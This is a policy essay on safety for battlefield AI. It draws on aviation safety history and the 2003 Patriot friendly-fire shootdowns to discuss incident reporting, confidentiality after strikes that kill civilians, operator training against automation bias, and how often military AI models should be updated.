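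### Secrecy and the enemy

The Navy printed its mistakes in *Approach* for every squadron to read. But if the military published a report that a targeting model mistook a certain kind of truck for a missile launcher, an enemy could use those trucks as decoys. A central list of such weaknesses would also be an obvious target for spies.

Cybersecurity specialists usually report a flaw to the people who can repair it before they publish it. Militaries could do the same with AI, sending warnings to users over classified networks. This would work less well for flaws that nobody knows how to repair, because users would have to keep the secret and work around the problem indefinitely.

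An enemy also makes accidents harder to define. If jamming sends a drone into the wrong vehicle, the service might attribute it to enemy action, which its mishap rules exclude. An AI database should record the case anyway, because engineers need to know how the software responds to jamming. Unlike a cracked turbine blade, an enemy adapts. Thirty thousand accident-free uses against one opponent are weak evidence of how the system will perform against another.

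### Proposals so far

Most civilian proposals borrow openly from aviation. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the aviation safety researcher Higgins suggests an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, unions and government formed in 1997 to find hazards before they caused crashes. The airlines agreed not to compete on safety. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the Washington advocacy group ARI, calls for a voluntary, confidential federal hub. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, similar to the board that investigates civilian crashes.

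Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on press coverage and volunteers. The Federation of American Scientists considers two of the main ones better suited to public accountability than to government use.

The Pentagon has tried to set up AI incident reporting once before. In November 2023 its Responsible AI toolkit listed an "AI Incident Repository", but staff could not yet open it because the department was still building it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023). In June 2026 lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026)), so the repository had presumably not become such a program.

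The most complete military plan is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026. It would create one program for the whole department, under an official chosen by the secretary. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report problems, and the official would have access to logs and model information. After the most serious class of incident, the department would have to confirm that its corrective measures were in place before it continued using the system, which is close to grounding an aircraft type. But the same official would decide which incidents belonged in that class.

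Three Senate bills cover other parts of the problem:

- U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff, would have the Pentagon's operational testing office keep a central record of failures and unintended behavior in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would also require records detailed enough to review each engagement afterward. However, it exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify possible targets from that requirement, so vendors could argue over whether it covered software like Maven.
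- U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require logging before the military deployed AI for uses such as recommending targets. Makers of advanced models would have 72 hours to report theft or tampering and seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities or worrying behavior.
- A bill that Gillibrand introduced with Senator Jim Banks has similar deadlines but applies to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

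By July, both the House and Senate versions of the defense bill had provisions on AI incident reporting, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the two armed services committees over the bill (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

The Wiley lawyers object that the House definitions of an incident and a vulnerability are extremely broad. They also warn that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if the government records every weakness. That would be a real drawback, since faults are cheapest to find in early trials. Exempting prototypes would reduce the problem, but it would also leave out failures like the drone-boat collision off California, which happened in a test.

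### The database and near-miss reports

A central database carries over from aviation with two changes. It needs to record how often AI is used as well as the errors, and it needs to cover mistakes that involve AI even when the AI worked correctly. The House draft is unclear on the second point. It covers events in which an AI system "causes" unintended harm or could have caused it. If Maven correctly displayed a wrong entry from another agency's database, officials could argue that the AI had not caused the harm. Covering any case in which staff used AI at a step leading to the harm would avoid that argument.

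Near-miss reporting would need the least change to work for battlefield AI. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Defense Department, note that near misses may share precursors with accidents. Software can collect some near misses automatically, because every recommendation that a user rejects is a possible error. But a low rejection rate can mean either that the system is good or that its users approve everything. Managers could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a known wrong target during exercises, as airports do with images of fake weapons to test their X-ray screeners.

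Higgins suggests putting a report button in every AI interface. In the military, this would produce too many reports to read, a problem the Navy's anonymous "Anymouse" forms never had. If each of Maven's 80,000 users reported one bad answer a month, 50 staff members who each read 20 reports a day would get through about a quarter of them. The center would have to sort reports by seriousness, probably with AI, then read the most serious ones and a random sample of the rest.

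A report from a Maven user could include the whole session. Investigators could use it to answer many of the questions that they could not ask the Navy's anonymous writers, but it would also identify the user. ARI's approach is a sensible compromise because it lets the reporter reveal his identity to the hub's staff and nobody else.

### Privilege when a strike kills civilians

The services designed safety privilege for crashes in which the dead were usually military people who had accepted some risk. After a strike that kills civilians, the same promise of confidentiality could shield someone who killed them unlawfully, and the victims' families never agreed to it.

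The Geneva Conventions also oblige governments to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and bring them to court. Most targeting mistakes are not crimes. A planner who reasonably trusted a wrong database entry has probably not committed one, but a planner who approved strikes in 20 seconds, knowing that many of the targets were wrong, might have. Investigators would have to promise confidentiality at the start, before they could know which kind of case they had.

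The House draft protects people who report in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", but does not stop a prosecutor from using what they say. Schiff's bill offers confidentiality, except for significant misconduct such as breaking the law. That exception is fairer to victims, but it gives the person who knows most about a bad strike a reason to stay silent. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft would also require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for AI-assisted attacks. That is good for accountability, but it gives more witnesses a reason to fear reporting.

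Mixing the two kinds of inquiry can also undermine a prosecution. In September 2007 guards from the American security company Blackwater shot dead 17 Iraqis in Baghdad's Nisour Square. They gave statements to State Department investigators on the understanding that prosecutors could not use them. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the charges because prosecutors had drawn on those statements. An appeals court revived the case, but a jury did not convict any of the guards until 2014.

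Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each. In civil aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and controllers, but its protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

The military could draw the line for AI in roughly the same place. Near misses, and crashes that damage only the service's own equipment, could have full privilege. After a strike that may have killed civilians unlawfully, the legal inquiry should go first, and safety investigators should wait to interview anyone who might face charges. They could still start work the same day by examining the logs. Like the cracked propeller in *Machin v. Zuckert*, logs provide the same evidence whether or not they are shared, so both inquiries could have copies.

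The drawback is that logs do not show why a tired analyst trusted the screen, or whether a commander was pressing for more targets. Safety investigators might wait a year to learn this while other headquarters kept using the same software. That is a serious loss, but I think promising secrecy to people who may have committed a crime would do more damage. The *Reynolds* case, in which secrecy hid the Air Force's own mistakes, is another reason for caution. The widows in that case were at least able to sue, which would be much harder for families in Minab.

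### An office outside the command

An independent office matters more for AI than it did for jets, because a mistaken strike is easier to hide than a missing aircraft. A headquarters can decide that the strike hit a valid target and end the investigation. A command that investigated its own AI-assisted strikes would have the same power that Air Force commands had over crash reports before 1995, with less physical evidence to contradict its findings.

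The Air Force's old objection that outside investigators would second-guess commanders is stronger during a war. An office that could demand records and publish findings, but could not overrule a commander during a battle, would answer much of that objection. The office would need one stronger power, to suspend a faulty version of the software, but it might have to leave that version in use if troops would be in more danger without it.

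No existing office is well suited to investigating battlefield AI incidents. The services' safety centers know how to investigate, but their mishap rules do not cover strikes like the one on Minab. The CDAO is responsible for deploying AI quickly, which could conflict with investigating its failures. The operational testing office, which Schiff's bill would use, is independent of the commands and knows how to evaluate weapons. But Hegseth's cuts left it with less than a tenth as many people as the Air Force had working on flight safety in the early 1950s, when investigators did not have to examine software.

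## Would standard training, manuals and fewer designs work for battlefield AI?

The Navy's replacement air groups and NATOPS manuals aimed to prevent crews' mistakes, whereas investigators can start work only after something has gone wrong. In 2003 the Army took a highly automated weapon to war with poorly trained crews, and their mistakes suggest what a course and a manual for AI would have to cover.

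### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them. A crew member has to authorize each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in much more crowded skies, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode.

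Patriot crews switched to automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle every step. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the Army came home overconfident. It then cut crews' training and put less experienced people in the job. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode, but by 2002 it was the default in Army guidance.

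Three things went wrong during the invasion of Iraq in 2003:

- On March 23, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both airmen died.
- Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.
- About a week after that, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to get a second look before any shot. A battalion officer ordered them back to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. Its missile searched for a target, found a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

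Patriot's error rate was low per friendly flight but high per target fired at. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to stop. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 flights. But American crews fired at only 11 targets, and two of those were friendly, an error rate of 18 percent. When real targets are this rare, a large share of a system's alarms will be false even if it hardly ever mistakes a friend for an enemy.

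The crews had instead absorbed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Tests had shown that the software confused aircraft with missiles, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army's board of inquiry criticized that training for its "rote drills". *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing also blamed 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, during which operators lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

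Better training might not have saved the aircraft. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by their radio replies worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) doubts that more experienced operators could have cut the risk much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the machine.

The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Trainees now learn how to question the system's classification of a target. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But the Army barely lengthened the courses, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In later tests of new software, crews made the same kinds of mistake whenever events didn't follow the script.

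### Teaching people when to distrust the output

Maven has about 80,000 users, far too many to put through anything like a replacement air group. Most don't need that kind of training, but the people who propose, check or approve targets do. They should qualify before they join a headquarters that is choosing real targets.

They would need to learn what the system gets wrong, how often, and why false alarms are common when targets are rare. They would also need practice in checking the evidence behind a recommendation. An analyst trained to ask for the date of the newest image might have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab, if he had been given time to ask.

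The course would have to include errors that nobody warned the trainees about. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley wants trainees to face "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system. Instructors should score the errors caught and the good targets rejected separately, because a single accuracy score can favor a trainee who approves everything. If five of an exercise's 100 recommendations are wrong, that trainee is right 95 times. A trainee who catches four of the five errors but also rejects ten good targets is right only 89 times, although he has prevented four wrong strikes.

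Operators can also distrust automation too much. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research center, compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air defense system for ships. The two have similar automation, but the Navy trained its crews to make decisions themselves. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. Hawley adds that operators who interfere too much during a large missile attack could be overwhelmed. A good course would teach people which outputs to trust and which to doubt.

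Simulation should work better for battlefield AI than it did for jets, because a planner works at a screen and the training version can look exactly like the real one. Simulations can also replay a past campaign with the errors left in.

Simulators are weaker at preparing people for the boredom of real duty, because trainees expect trouble in an exercise. During tests of Aegis, crews could often work out roughly when and from where the next threat would come. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defense commander at Fort Bliss, described the problem on real duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A planner who has approved 300 good targets in a row faces much the same problem. One course at the start of a posting would not keep him alert, so his unit would have to keep testing him.

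### A manual for software that keeps changing

Aviation has long had standards that cover the pilot as well as the machine. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, a 2023 article for Breaking Defense, former Air Force flight test engineer O'Connor points to the Pentagon's standard for flying qualities. It specifies how an aircraft should behave with a person at the controls, including how sensitive the controls should be. O'Connor wants similar standards for AI, and wants it tested on realistic tasks. He also recommends finding AI's limits the way flight testers find an aircraft's. They begin with a short flight in the conditions where they are most confident, then move beyond those conditions in small steps. The results set the "envelope", the limits within which ordinary crews may operate.

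An AI manual could use the same idea, but O'Connor concedes that if a model keeps changing, so does its envelope. The practical answer is to divide the manual in two.

| Part | Contents | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core manual | Who may approve a target, how recent the images must be, what independent evidence is needed, what to do if the model or network fails | When users agree on a better procedure |
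| Version supplement | Tasks tested, error rates, known faults, differences from the previous version | With every update |

The core of the manual could last for years, because a rule about old images, for example, applies to any model. As with NATOPS, the people who use the system should write the manual and be able to propose changes.

Patriot shows how a manual can fail. Its crews were good at their drills, and that made them think they were ready for combat. If a checklist only requires analysts to confirm a target, they will soon confirm it without looking. A better checklist would require something they can find only by looking, such as the date of the latest image and what has changed since the previous one.

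Software can also enforce the rules in its manual, which the Navy's blue manuals could not do. O'Connor suggests building limits into the system, or at least alerting users when they exceed one. Maven could withhold any target that has no recent image. Commanders would want a way around such a limit in an emergency, and aircraft makers differ on whether to allow one. Airbus generally prevents pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, while Boeing warns them but lets them go ahead. CSET finds both approaches safe when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to crews.

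Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of changing software without explaining the change well to pilots. The company added software that could push the nose down to prevent a stall. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed. Tesla had a similar but less serious problem in December 2023, when it changed the driver-assistance software in two million cars to stop misuse, and drivers could ignore the summary of the update.

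CSET recommends that organizations consider making users qualify again after an upgrade. If 5,000 of Maven's users work on targets and each spends an hour a month on the new supplement, that takes up the time of about 30 full-time staff. This is manageable, but an hour is enough only for a small update, and nobody could repeat a full course every 30 days.

### Does an update reset experience?

If every new AI model sets its users back as a new type of aircraft set pilots back, the 30-day rule would keep the forces permanently inexperienced with the models they use.

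As a rough calculation, suppose errors fall by 20 percent each time cumulative use doubles, close to the F-100's 18 percent, and a headquarters handles the same number of targets every month. If it keeps one version for a year, its error rate in the twelfth month will be about 45 percent of the rate in the first. If it changes models monthly and loses all its experience each time, the rate will not fall unless the models improve. To keep total errors for the year as low as with one version, each model would have to make about 10 percent fewer errors than the one before.

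AI models might well improve that fast. Users also keep their knowledge of the screen, the data and the procedures after an update, so it is more like a new model of the same fighter than a new type. But they lose their sense of where the AI goes wrong, and they may not notice the loss because the new version looks the same on the screen, whereas an F-100 pilot could see that his aircraft had a bigger tail.

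Software also has advantages that no air force had with jets. Engineers can test a new version on thousands of past targets before anyone relies on it. They can also run it beside the old one during a campaign without showing users its results. At the pace of the war with Iran, 30 days would give about 10,000 targets for comparison. If the two versions disagreed on 2 percent of them, analysts would have only about 200 cases to examine. The comparison would not catch errors that both versions made, such as trusting the same outdated database, or show how users will react to the new version.

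A software correction can reach every copy at once, but only if someone decides to send it. In February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The Patriot computer defending it had been running for so long that a timing error had spoiled its tracking. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

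### Testing first, or learning in use

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) expects competition to tempt armed forces to field AI before testing is complete, as the Navy did with its early jets. Fearing that its rival will field AI first, each side could cut its testing to keep up and put unreliable systems into service. He calls this danger a "race to the bottom" on safety. He does not think countries are in an AI arms race in the usual sense, because their military spending on AI was too small a share of defense budgets.

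His best example is the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Pressed for time, the program flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Scharre also explains that a slow bureaucracy can still skip important tests. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's chief buyer later called "acquisition malpractice".

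Testing takes longer than the present rules allow. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, records that one trial of new Patriot software with soldiers ran from May 2012 to January 2013. Under the 30-day rule, about eight new models could have arrived in those eight months. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should certify autonomous weapons before it awards a contract, because opportunities to oversee a system are largely fixed once it is in the field. Patriot supports this argument, since its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could step in, and training could not add more.

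Ding's study is the strongest case against finishing a design and then freezing it. He argues that software causes accidents when contractors write the requirements first and let users try the result only at the end, when changing it is too expensive. He uses process tracing, reconstructing the steps that led from a suspected cause to an outcome. In each case he also tests two rival explanations. The first is that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and the second is that well-run organizations can prevent them.

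| Case | Outcome | What Ding traces it to |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Shot down an airliner | Displays that did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing. An engineer at the manufacturer had argued for this and lost |
| Patriot, 2003 | Shot down friendly aircraft | Makers who left users to cope with faults in classification |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died | Touch-screen steering, designed without consulting the Navy's own human factors experts |
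| Kabul airlift, 2021 | More than 120,000 people flown out | Planning software that an Air Force team kept adapting with its users |

During the airlift, the planning software began to fail because there were so many flights. Its team, Kessel Run, repaired it within 12 hours with help from users.

Ding gives good evidence that designers' early decisions contributed to the three accidents, but much less evidence that constant revision is safer. He chose the three cases because they ended in accidents, and did not count systems built the same way that had no accidents. His only successful example of constant revision lasted 17 days, and he says the approach may not suit nuclear command systems.

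His findings do not support the 30-day rule either. Kessel Run's engineers changed their own software in response to what users told them. A commercial model that arrives every month is also new, but the planners who will use it had no part in designing it, so it can be as finished and unfamiliar to them as anything a contractor delivered in the 1980s.

In the CSET study *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, Sweeney (2025), a serving officer, proposes closing that gap by placing AI engineers in ordinary units. They would start with tedious, low-risk jobs such as scheduling. A new fuel-planning tool, for example, should not be used for the first time on a flight across an ocean. Sweeney also wants the Air Force to investigate AI hazards through its existing safety system and to keep one general in charge of AI for six to ten years. By comparison, Rear Admiral William Moffett had 12 years to build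 up the Navy's carrier aviation.

But Sweeney wants as many units as possible to try as many uses as possible, as Ukraine has done with drones, and to drop the uses that fail, rather than settle on a few designs. He supports this with history and an imagined engineer's career, not with results from units that have tried it. Still, the argument is strong in a war. If the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone with last year's software may be useless, however well its operators know it.

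The two positions fit different jobs. Scheduling software and the guidance of cheap drones can change quickly, because most failures do little harm and somebody notices them. Software that recommends buildings to bomb should change slowly, because its errors kill people and may go unnoticed. The forces could still buy it from more than one company, as the Navy did with its jets, and a second company's model might catch errors that the first one misses. But each version should stay in use long enough for auditors to measure its performance and users to learn its faults.

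### What safety cost the Navy

In his talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, Dunn said that safety and combat readiness both improved once the replacement air groups were fully working, and that people asked why the Navy had not set them up before. He saw no loss of capability over the half-century he studied. He gave no readiness figures, and he helped run the system he was praising. But his claim is plausible, because a jet lost in training is not available for combat, and the Navy kept introducing new jets while its accident rate fell.

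Unlike crashes, AI errors do not always weaken the force that makes them. The Navy also set up its training groups in peacetime, while American commanders adopted AI targeting on a large scale during a war.

Patriot is a better parallel, and it supports Dunn. The Army had trained Patriot crews to act quickly and trust the system, but after the second shootdown, the Air Force took away their authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came.

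Still, Patriot crews did need to act quickly. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably destroyed every one. Crews who stopped to check each track might have let some through. Scharre quotes Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if rivals let machines make faster decisions, even bad ones. Missile defense may have to be automated.

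Most of the targets struck in Iran probably allowed more time. If an independent check took an analyst an hour, checking 340 targets a day would take about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 125 people, but planners could have spread that work over the weeks before the war. Both numbers are small compared with 80,000 users. The delay would do far more harm with a mobile missile launcher, which could drive away or fire within the hour.
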